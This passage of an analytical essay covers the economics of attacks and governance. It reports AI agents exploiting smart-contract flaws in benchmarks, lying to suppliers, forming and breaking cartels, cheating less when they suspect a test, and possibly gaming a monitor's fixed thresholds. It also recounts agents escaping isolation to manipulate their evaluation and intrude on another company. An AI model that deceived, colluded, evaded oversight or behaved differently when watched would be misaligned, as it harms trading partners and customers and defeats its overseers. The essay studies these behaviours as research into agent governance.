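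The attacker could also pay existing miners to take part. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) estimates the expected cost for Bitcoin at no more than about $310 million, at 2023 prices. The cost is low because each small miner has little effect on the outcome. Suppose a miner expects to earn 1,000 if Bitcoin survives and, by joining, raises the attack's chance of success by one in 10,000. Joining then costs the miner 0.1 on average, so a payment of 1 is enough, even though the miner loses 1,000 if the attack succeeds. A single miner who controlled the whole network would want far more. Feichtinger and colleagues make a similar point about DAOs, where small holders can rationally sell their votes cheaply.

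If the attack cut Bitcoin's price by 20%, a short position of about $1.6 billion would cover the expected cost. That was roughly 30% of one day's trading at the time. But the estimate comes from a theoretical model, and the paper puts the largest possible cost at about $60 billion. The attacker would also need to collect the winnings from exchanges that might freeze withdrawals or fail after the attack.

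The 2019 survey describes an even cheaper method for currencies where control depends on holding coins. An attacker announces an attack and offers to buy coins. Holders who believe the announcement expect their coins to become worthless and sell them for next to nothing, which gives the attacker the majority needed for the attack. As with a currency peg, the outcome depends largely on what each holder expects the others to do.

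*A Novel Classification of Attacks on Blockchain Layers* (2024) recommends that regulators supervise cryptocurrency derivatives markets. Limits on short positions would reduce the attacker's exposure, but the attacker could get around them by using multiple accounts, as with limits in prediction markets.

### What it costs an AI agent to find a flaw

Beanstalk's attacker used a weakness in the voting rules, but many smart contracts lose money through ordinary programming errors. In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, published SCONE-bench, a test of how well AI agents find and use such errors. It contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agents worked on copies of the blockchain, so no real money was at risk.

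Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some of these attacks may have appeared in the models' training data. Three models took up to $4.6 million from contracts that attackers first exploited after the models' training data ended, and two flaws accounted for 92% of that amount.

These totals are a poor guide to profit, because every contract in the test was known to have a flaw, and an attacker also has to search through sound ones. Xiao and colleagues also ran two agents on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. The search with GPT-5, the cheaper model, cost $3,476 in computing, or $1.22 a run.

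Searching pays when

(chance that a run finds a flaw) × (average takings) > cost of a run

This is the payoff condition without the expected penalty. GPT-5 found a flaw in about one contract in 1,425, and the average flaw was worth $1,847, so each run brought in an average of $1.30 and cost $1.22. The total profit of $218 would not have paid for the time of the people who set up the search.

The profit is small, but it grows quickly as computing gets cheaper. At $1.22 a run, the average flaw has to be worth at least $1,738 to cover the cost of finding it. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens (units of text) needed for a successful attack fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of every run fell by that much, the average flaw would have to be worth only about $520. The search covered only contracts with at least $1,000 available for trading, which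 excluded about 20,600 others that had passed every earlier filter. Cheaper runs would make many of those worth searching too.

Other attackers were already searching the same contracts. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, someone who had discovered it independently used it to take about $1,000.

### Newer models

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on a test of draining money from flawed contracts, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The test draws on 117 flaws, mostly from auditing competitions. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits contracts, found that at least four flaws labelled high-severity could not be exploited in practice, too few to explain the improvement.

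Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, updated SCONE-bench in May with 12 attacks from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the takings of Anthropic's newest models were doubling every 0.7 months. This doubling time is rough, because with so few contracts one large success can greatly change the total. Mythos Preview's success on every contract is clearer evidence of its ability.

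*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), published in June, is the largest of these tests, with 541 past attacks. On a subset of 200, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at a cost of $478, or $2.39 a case. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million for about $74. Huang and colleagues told the agents which function contained the flaw and what type it was, whereas a real attacker would also have to pay for the search. The results show that once someone has located a flaw, the cost of computing hardly limits who can use it.

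### AI audits before launch

A developer can run the same agents before an attacker does. Suppose a new contract will hold $1 million, and a single run has the same one-in-1,425 chance of finding a flaw as in the GPT-5 search. If an attacker could use the flaw to take everything, the users' expected loss is about $700, while a run costs $1.22. Contracts that hold so much money probably have fewer flaws than the small ones in that search, but a run would still be worth its price if flaws were a hundred times rarer.

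An audit has to come before launch because developers often can't repair a contract afterwards. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in Huang and colleagues' collection were designed to allow upgrades. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one flawed contract and found no way to contact the developers of the other.

Agents have also been better at attacking contracts than at repairing them. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% on attacks and 23.4% on repairs. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. An attack that took half the money earned half the credit, while a repair had to stop the theft and keep every legitimate use working. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but nearly all of those repairs also blocked honest users. OpenAI reports that agents looking for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one, which may be enough for an attacker but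 not for an auditor, who has to find every flaw.

A clean audit can also become outdated. The security firm Omnicia audited Beanstalk's contracts, but said it finished before the developers introduced the weakness that the attacker used. Developers therefore need a new audit after every change, and cheap AI agents make these repeated audits more affordable.

Auditors also tend to check the code and not the voting rules. Of the 28 real incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues collected, 14 involved gaining control of tokens and 9 involved flaws in code, yet almost all the serious problems that audits had found were flaws in code. The AI tests have a similar gap, since Huang and colleagues say theirs does not represent attacks that take several transactions, such as manipulating a vote. An agent that audits a DAO should also have to work out what someone could do if they held a billion dollars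 for a single transaction.

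## Language-model agents in simulated markets, with and without penalties

The agents that attacked blockchain contracts had instructions to find and exploit flaws. Most businesses will instead tell a language-model agent to make money and let it choose the methods. In 2023 the safety organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-4, working as a simulated stock trader under pressure to perform, traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. In newer simulations agents compete with one another, and one of these simulations tests whether penalties change their behaviour.

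### A vending machine and a year to make money

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500, a simulated vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year. In the competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

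Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six solo runs for each of three new models and four Arena games between them. The table shows their average final balances.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
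| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |

None of the three models fixed prices, but all of them lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 a can for soda but told a competing supplier in an email that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The competing supplier matched the invented price, which would save $350 on 1,000 cans.

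Such lies exploit the market without destroying it, and the agent still needs suppliers next month. But if most buyers invented rival quotes, suppliers would stop believing them, and honest buyers could no longer use real ones. An agent can also score high without lying. GPT-6 Astra earned $15,515 alone, more than any of the three, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied.

Price-fixing has varied between model releases. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in its Arena games, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

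The agents often broke the cartel agreements they made. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Customers gain when a cartel breaks down, so the agents' dishonesty towards each other partly undid the harm from their collusion.

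The simulated earnings are a poor guide to real ones. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models started 15 real businesses. Each business had $1,000, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The agents had only 77 hours to make money, though, and they had less room for misconduct than in the simulator because the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds.

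### Two firms that divide a market

The vending games show what agents do when they are scored only on money. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether penalties would change that behavior, using a simpler market in which they could measure collusion. The market was a Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The experiment builds on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues.

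Two firms can each make products A and B. Firm 1 makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while Firm 2 makes A for 50 and B for 40. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. If Firm 2 makes r units of A, Firm 1 earns most on A by making 60 − r/2. If Firm 1 makes q units of A, Firm 2 earns most on A by making 50 − q/2. Both conditions hold when Firm 1 makes about 46.7 units of A and Firm 2 about 26.7, which puts the price at 63.33. Product B works the same way with the firms reversed.

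| What the firms make | Price of A | Price of B | Profit of Firm 1 | Profit of Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both products, in competition | 63.33 | 63.33 | 1,444 | 1,444 |
| 60 units each, of the cheaper product only | 70 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| The same, but Firm 1 adds 20 units of B | 70 | 60 | 2,000 | 1,200 |

Dividing the market earns each firm 356 more a round than competing, and buyers pay more for fewer goods. Either firm can gain another 200 in a round by starting to produce the other's product. If doing so ends the division permanently, the division lasts if each firm values profit in the next round at least 36% as much as profit in the present one. Neither firm has to send a message, because each can see what the other produced.

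Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had language models run both firms. They prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit and gave it the firm's costs, a limit of 100 units a round, the results of the last 30 rounds and its own notes. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small, fast models from 2025. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, making six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three regimes, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

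In the regime with no rules, the agents received only the prompt above. In the regime with written principles, the prompt also prohibited the agents from coordinating output, leaving products to a competitor, or holding back output to raise prices. It warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions, but no penalty followed. The third regime added a public rulebook that programs enforced.

### How the governance graph works

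The researchers call their rulebook a governance graph. It lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them, and it is fixed before the first round.

| State | Consequence | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | To Warning, on evidence of collusion |
| Warning | A public notice, at no cost | Back to Active when it expires, or to Fined if the evidence persists |
| Fined | Loss of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200 | To Active or Credited after clean rounds, or to Suspended |
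| Suspended | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Back to Active when the time is up |
| Credited | A short period of rehabilitation | To Active, or back to Warning on new evidence |

Each round, a program called the Oracle searches the public record of output, prices and market shares for firms that change output together, firms whose outputs stay unusually close, a product that one firm dominates, and a firm that concentrates on one product. It opens a case when the evidence crosses a fixed threshold, and does not use a language model.

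The published rules then determine the move. A program called the Controller checks that the graph permits this move from the firm's current state, applies the sanction and records the case in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. Before the next decision, each agent reads a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

A firm earns a credit for two clean rounds in a row and can spend it to lower its fine by one step. Without a way to lower its fine, a firm that forfeits all its profit would have no reason to stop colluding, because it would earn nothing whatever it produced.

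Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues require the expected penalty to be at least as large as the gain, as the payoff condition does. In the example, a 35% fine takes 630 from a profit of 1,800, so the expected fine exceeds the gain of 356 if the chance of being fined is above 56%. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough.

### What the penalties changed

The experiment measured collusion by how far the firms had divided the market, using two measures, concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. In the example, it is 0.54 under competition and 1 when one firm makes all of the product, a rise of 86%. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm spreads its output over the two products. The researchers combined both measures into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). A complete division of the market in the example would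 reach tier 4.

| Measure | No rules | Written principles | Enforced rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The enforced rulebook had a large effect. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, is conventionally considered large above 0.8. For the average tier, d was 1.28 compared with no rules and 1.21 compared with written principles. Compared with no rules, d was 1.05 for concentration and 1.51 for specialisation. The average tier fell in all six pairings, which would happen by chance about one time in 64. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so collusion did not depend on the agents sharing a model.

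Written principles made little difference on average, but they had opposite effects on different models. They lowered the tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did. The experiment tested only one text, placed in the prompt of small models, and not principles that a developer trains into a model. Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about thirty times in a game scored only on money, so some models do refrain from colluding without a fine.

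It is less certain that the fines themselves produced the improvement, because each agent under the enforced rulebook also received notices every round with feedback on how it was doing and advice to diversify across products. The experiment did not include a regime with the same notices but no fines, which would have separated the two effects. The threat alone was not enough in most runs, since 81 of the 90 involved at least one warning or sanction. Across all runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

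A more basic weakness is that the rulebook penalised the same things the experiment used to measure success. Suppose each firm makes 35 units of its cheaper product and 25 of the other. Both products then sell for 70, as they do when the firms divide the market completely, and each firm earns 1,550 instead of the competitive 1,444. But this cartel would score 0, because the firms are less specialised than honest competitors would be. The Oracle might still detect that the firms' outputs stay close together, depending on its threshold. Nothing in the results suggests that the agents found this scheme, but the tiers could not have revealed it.

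The agents may also have learned to do only enough to satisfy the monitor. A firm counted as recovered if its concentration was at most 0.65. With the costs in the example, the average concentration works out to about 0.63 under the enforced rulebook, compared with 0.54 under competition. This is only suggestive, because the average could combine very different runs, but the researchers list the gaming of fixed thresholds among the limitations of their design.

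The researchers chose the size of the fines and credits in earlier trials in the same market, then kept them unchanged and collected new runs for the results. This rules out picking the best run afterward, but it does not show that the same settings would work in another market or with more capable models.

### Agents that may have recognised the test

The Cournot prompt never mentions a test, and the paper reports no check on whether the agents suspected one. They may well have, since firms selling "Product A" and "Product B" look like a textbook exercise. Only the rules section of the prompt differed between the three regimes, so any suspicion probably affected the overall level of collusion more than the differences between regimes.

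At least one model in the vending simulation knew it was being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which recalled details from the paper about the benchmark. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and a customer's complaint for a test question. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it ranked twelfth.

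Telling a model that it is being tested can also change how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

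cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewing system found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed. The direction matters for the vending results. A model that expects inspection may behave better than it would in a real business, while a model that believes its suppliers are fictional may lie to them more freely.

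### Whether payoffs can govern any agent

The Cournot experiment is part of a larger argument. In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training can leave a model with goals its developer did not intend. They cite a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand end. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that if developers cannot be sure of a model's goals, they should design its environment so that compliance is its best choice.

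The experiment does not test that conclusion, because its agents had a known goal. The prompt told them to maximise profit, and the fines reduced their profit. The character Anchor in the simulated town showed that a penalty does not deter an agent if it has no bearing on the agent's goal. A suspension would affect a wider range of goals than a fine, because a firm that produces nothing also has no market share.

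The best reply is that nearly every goal requires resources. Pierucci and colleagues point to theoretical work on why agents with very different aims would all seek money, access and their own survival. If so, a sanction that removes resources should deter most agents, whatever their final goals. But the same agents have an equally general reason to avoid detection. An agent that expects a fine of 630 gains by hiding its conduct if hiding costs less than the fine. Pierucci and colleagues also warn that capable agents may hide their abilities and deceive their evaluators.

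Enforcement therefore depends heavily on what the enforcer can see. The Oracle had a public record of every unit each firm produced, but no such record would expose the vending agents' lies, which were in private emails. Andon Labs caught the lies because it could read the models' reasoning and look up the prices they had actually paid. A regulator would need similar access to a firm's logs.

Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody meant them to have. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, supposed to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.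 An enforcer that watched only the approved channels would have missed the coordination.

Even an enforcer that has enough information today may fall behind. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that people, institutions and other programs all adapt to a newly deployed AI system, but at different speeds. A developer can update a model in days, while a legislature may need years to revise a law. Agents can adapt to a rulebook with fixed thresholds, so its writers would have to keep testing it against new models and changing it.

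### Copies, replacements and reputation

Törnberg notes that human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reputations, but an owner can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent. The Cournot experiment did not include such changes, because each firm kept the same identity throughout a run.

Suppose owners could register a new agent under a new name whenever they liked. In the enforced runs that led to a sanction, the first sanction took effect around round five on average. By then, two firms that had divided the market from the start would each have earned about 1,780 more than by competing. If a new registration cost less than that, each owner could profit by retiring the agent at its first warning and starting again with a clean record. The graph's gradual steps from warning to fine would then protect offenders, because owners could replace their agents before any fine. The owner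 could also copy the old agent's notes into the new one, so it would know how to divide the market from its first round.

Free replacement also weakens the informal penalty for breaking a promise. A vending agent that undercuts its partners after agreeing on a price should find it harder to make another deal. The Arena agents wrote to one another under pseudonyms. If an agent could change its pseudonym at will, its rivals could protect themselves only by distrusting every newcomer, including honest ones.

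Reconfiguration causes the reverse problem, because the name stays the same while the behaviour changes. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year of vending costs $810 in computing with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. An owner who switched from Astra to Sol would save $706 and keep Astra's reputation for honesty, although Sol lies to suppliers. Changing the model can also improve conduct, as with Opus 5.5, which colluded less than Opus 5. In both cases, a trading partner who relied on the old record would misjudge the new agent.

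Törnberg concludes that the people or organisations operating the agents must be identifiable and accountable, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. In the Cournot market, a replacement agent would then inherit its predecessor's warnings and fines, and the record that suppliers consult would show a switch from Astra to Sol. Törnberg applies the idea in MoltJournal, an experimental scientific journal for AI agents, which holds persistent operators responsible and records the model behind each contribution.

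This stops an owner from escaping a fine by replacing the agent, but the owner can still set up a new company to operate the next one. The registry would have to identify the people who control the company, as banks already must for many business accounts. Törnberg also warns that rules borrowed from human institutions may work differently on agents, and proposes testing this by running matched groups of agents under different rules. A useful test of the governance graph would let some owners replace their agents at will, attach the sanctions to the agent in half of the runs and to the owner in the other half, and measure prices as well as market shares.

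## Who profits when a government falls or stays weak

The agents in the Cournot experiment were fined under rules they could not change. Outside a simulation, governments write and enforce such rules, so an agent that gains from a government's fall may also escape that government's penalties. Most of the evidence that political disorder can be profitable is about people and companies, and the best of it concerns coups that the United States secretly planned during the Cold War.

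### Share prices and secret coups

Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, studied CIA attempts to remove the governments of Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile after each had taken over foreign companies' property. Using declassified documents, they dated 22 secret decisions, such as President Eisenhower's approval of the Iranian coup on 11 July 1953. Most of the decisions made a coup more likely, and the rest cancelled one or scaled it back. The researchers then checked whether the companies' share prices moved more than the wider market could explain, which should not have happened if the decisions had stayed secret.

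The study estimates that the share price of a company that had lost all its assets to nationalisation would have risen 9.4% in the four days after an authorisation and 13.4% in sixteen. The companies it examined had lost assets worth an average of 17.9% of their market value, so their shares rose about 1.6% in four days. The Belgian mining company Union Minière, which had a third of its value at stake in Congo, gained 7.6%.

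Public news does not seem to explain the rise. When Dube and colleagues left out days when the *New York Times* mentioned both the country and its leader, the four-day effect grew to 12.5%. When they shifted the dates by 5 to 40 days, the effect disappeared. In the four countries where the coup succeeded, about three-quarters of the total gain came before the coup.

The study cannot identify the traders or the source of the leaks. It found no significant reaction in Chile or in Cuba, where the press had already reported much of the planning. It does not establish whether the companies' interests influenced any decision to overthrow a government.

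The payoff condition requires both exposure and influence, and a trader who buys shares on a leak has only exposure. Some companies also sought influence. ITT, an American telephone company with about $107 million of assets at stake in Chile, offered the CIA $1 million to overthrow President Allende's government. Leaving aside any penalty, the offer would have covered its cost if it raised ITT's chance of keeping those assets by just under one percentage point.

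The companies gained from a friendly successor government, not from disorder alone. Guatemala had four interim governments in the 11 days after President Arbenz resigned, and the first junta opposed returning United Fruit's land. The estimated return for a fully nationalised company was −10.3% over the coup, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The estimated return was 22.7% on the first day of the CIA-backed government, which later returned the land.

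### Bandits who settle and bandits who move on

A coup can also install a ruler who profits from the country's output for years. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) explains why such a ruler may treat people better than a passing thief would. In 1920s China, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily, but most apparently preferred him to the roving bandit White Wolf, whose army he defeated.

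Suppose a valley produces a harvest worth 100 a year. A roving bandit takes all of it, and the farmers stop planting. A stationary bandit takes half every year and keeps other thieves away, so the farmers go on planting. A bandit with a discount factor above 0.5 gains more by settling down, unless they expect rivals to drive them out soon. Olson argues that a ruler with no reason to consider the future becomes a roving bandit again.

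A ruler who collects a share of everyone's income has what Olson calls an encompassing interest, a stake in the whole society large enough to affect the ruler's choices. The same reasoning applies to any agent that owns a share s of an economy. If the agent can seize 1 unit by causing the economy a total loss of L, it gains 1 and loses s × L, so it refrains only if L is more than 1/s. An agent that owns 1% refrains only if the economy's loss exceeds 100, while one that owns 50% refrains once the loss exceeds 2. Olson estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop until the damage is at least a hundred times its gain.

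Giving agents a larger stake, for example through legal property rights, therefore looks like a remedy, but it concentrates power because an agent's influence grows with its stake. At most two agents can each own half an economy, and an agent that large could outspend almost anyone who tried to restrain it. Fifty copies of an agent that each managed 1% would be as careful as a single owner of half only if they all maximised their joint total, and that shared goal would also give them a reason to act together politically.

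A ruler with a large stake in a country's income can still tax it heavily. Suppose that income is 100 without taxes and falls by 1 for each percentage point of tax. A self-interested autocrat sets the rate at 50%, which maximizes revenue at 25 and leaves the subjects with 25. A 10% tax would leave them with 81. Olson notes that a ruling majority would choose a lower rate than the autocrat, because its members also earn incomes that the tax reduces.

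Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson assumes a stationary bandit who comes close to maximising profit, which real ones such as Stalin and Mao did not. A program trained on profit fits that assumption better. But if its reward stops at the end of the day, it gains nothing from later income, so it has the incentives of a roving bandit however much it owns.

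### Favours from a weak government

Many people who profit from a weak government would lose if it collapsed. Rent-seeking is spending money or effort to obtain income through political favours, such as a tariff or an exclusive licence, instead of producing something. According to Resources' *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, a typical interest group keeps everything it wins this way but bears only a tiny part of the resulting loss in output.

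Suppose an importer wants the only licence to sell medicines. A capable government auctions the licence, and competing bids leave the importer with no profit. A weak government gives it to the importer, who earns 10 a year. After a collapse, nobody keeps smugglers out, so the licence is worthless. The importer would pay up to 10 a year to prevent either a reform or a collapse.

But if a hundred firms each get such a favour, the government may lose the revenue and trust it needs to survive, and no single firm has much reason to stop.

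### When both trust and distrust are stable

Institutions also depend on people trusting one another enough to cooperate. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) models an adversary that manipulates this trust.

Two players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S. Each player also weights the other's payoff by w, so a player with w = 0 considers only its own payoff, and one with w = 1 counts both equally.

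Against a player who cooperates, cooperating is worth R + wR and defecting is worth T + wS. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone, if

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

Against a player who defects, defecting is worth P + wP and cooperating is worth S + wT, so mutual defection is an equilibrium if

w ≤ (P − S)/(T − P)

Between these limits, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the limits are 1/3 and 1. At a weight of 0.5, a player facing a cooperator gets 4.5 from cooperating and 4 from defecting, while a player facing a defector gets 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Each does best by copying what they expect the other to do, so a rumour that one of them will defect could end their cooperation.

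The range exists only if T + S is no greater than R + P. In the prisoner's dilemma between two network users, where the payoffs were delays, the range contains only the value 1/3, so an adversary would have almost no room to act.

### When it pays to keep trust fragile

Hirota's adversary earns the difference between what the players would get from full cooperation and what they actually get. If it makes both defect, it earns 2R − 2P, which is 2 in the example. It collects this once, when it causes the collapse, so it has a reason to wait only if the players' possible loss is growing. With no costs and a discount factor of 0.95, it gains by waiting if that loss grows by more than about 5.3% a period.

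A version revised in November 2026 works out an example in which the adversary must give up some of its payoff to act. T is 5, P is 2 and S is 0. R is 4 but may rise to 4.5, which would increase the loss from a collapse. The adversary can give up 0.1 a period to hold w, the players' regard for each other, at 0.5, where trust is fragile. If it does nothing, w recovers to 0.75 and only cooperation is stable. To cause a collapse, the adversary gives up 0.2 while trust is fragile and 0.4 after it has recovered, because it then has to lower w first.

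The table shows each plan's value to the adversary with a discount factor of 0.95. The last row extends the example to a smaller chance of growth.

| Chance each period that R rises | Collapse now | Pay to keep trust fragile until R rises | Do nothing until R rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 4 | 3.80 | 4.35 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 3 | 3.80 | 3.87 | 3.97 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.80 | 2.46 | 3.01 |

The adversary gains more from paying than from an immediate collapse when the expected growth is worth more than the delay and the payments. Paying must also be better than doing nothing, which here requires a chance of growth above about 53%. Its only benefit is to lower the cost of the later collapse by 0.2. If trust would have stayed fragile anyway, the adversary would never pay.

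The adversary in these examples always causes a collapse eventually. Hirota finds that a very patient adversary waits 100 periods on average when the maintenance cost is tiny, but it is still waiting for a larger disaster.

This adversary values other people's losses for their own sake, so the model fits a self-interested agent only when the agent gains from those losses. A rival state might gain from them, as might a trader who has bet on the country's decline.

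Hirota also considers a social media platform that earns a steady income from its users' arguments. Suppose fragile trust brings in 1 a period, containing the arguments costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The net income is then worth 18, so the platform would prefer a collapse only if it brought a one-off gain of more than 18. The platform need not be hostile to its users to keep trust fragile, and an AI system that maximises engagement could arrive at the same policy. But Hirota assumes, without testing it, that people use a platform most when they keep disagreeing.

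### Businesses that earn from political division

Two reports describe people who use AI to make money from political division. Tani's *Paid actors, AI writing* (2026) describes a video business whose "ghost creators" reach millions of viewers with nearly identical, sensationalised attacks on Democrats. Stan's *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (2026) reports that AI-generated channels draw large audiences with invented stories about Democratic-leaning states collapsing.

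People have this motive too. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes a network that makes money from hostility towards immigrants and Muslims. It runs more than 500 Facebook pages, with 2.8 million followers, and 39 websites that pose as American news outlets. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Hate for profit* (2026) describes a commercial network in Sri Lanka that spreads anti-migrant messages aimed at the UK.

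Olson's rule suggests why distance matters. A publisher in Cambodia who owns nothing in the United States bears none of the harm done there, and so has no financial reason to stop, however great the harm.

These cases provide little evidence about AI agents that profit from weak governments. The businesses earn money from attention, and their income does not show that any government became weaker. People run these businesses, and nothing in these reports suggests that an agent chose political conflict on its own. A plausible forecast is that an agent told only to maximise advertising income could discover that stories of collapse earn more than accurate ones.

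### Dispersed authority

Olson argues that democracy tends to emerge when no group is strong enough to rule alone. After the English civil wars, none of the rival groups could defeat all the others. By 1689, their best option was to share power through Parliament, with independent courts and a Bill of Rights to protect each group from the rest.

Dividing authority among several bodies makes a government harder to take over, but it can also make it easier to keep weak. Suppose a law needs the approval of three independent bodies, and an agent has a 50% chance of winning over each. The agent has a 12.5% chance of passing a law that hands it the treasury, because all three must approve, but an 87.5% chance of blocking a reform, because one refusal is enough. With a single body, both chances would be 50%.

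The protection also depends on the three bodies judging the law independently. If all three took advice from the same AI model, an argument that misled one would probably mislead the others, and the agent's chance of passing its law could rise from 12.5% towards 50%.

### Disclosure of interests

United Fruit's loss of land in Guatemala was public knowledge, so disclosing officials' ties to the company would have been more useful. According to Dube and colleagues, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had sat on United Fruit's board, and Thomas Dudley Cabot held senior posts at the State Department and at the company at different times. In Belgium, the minister who planned an operation against Congo's prime minister was the nephew of a Union Minière administrator.

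Disclosure works only if someone can act on it. In 1974 the Hughes-Ryan Act gave the US Congress more oversight of covert operations, which then became much less common. But the law was partly a response to public anger over the coup in Chile, and that anger may have discouraged new operations with or without the law.

The equivalent for an AI agent that lobbies or publishes would be to disclose who owns it and what the owner stands to gain, including any bets on political events. Readers can't learn the motive from a "made with AI" label alone.

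Such a label can still reduce the profit if a platform withholds payment from creators who omit it. On 3 March 2026, the social network X announced a rule of this kind, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. Creators who post AI-generated war videos without a label lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) notes that these creators can still share the videos.

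The rule reduces a creator's income without restricting speech, but its effect depends on how often X detects unlabelled videos. A creator who earns 10 a day would lose 900 from a first suspension. If X caught one unlabelled video in 20, the expected loss per video would be 45, so a video that earned 50 would still be profitable. The rule also covers only armed conflict, so it would not apply to an invented story about a failing state.

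### Limits on what a new government can hand out

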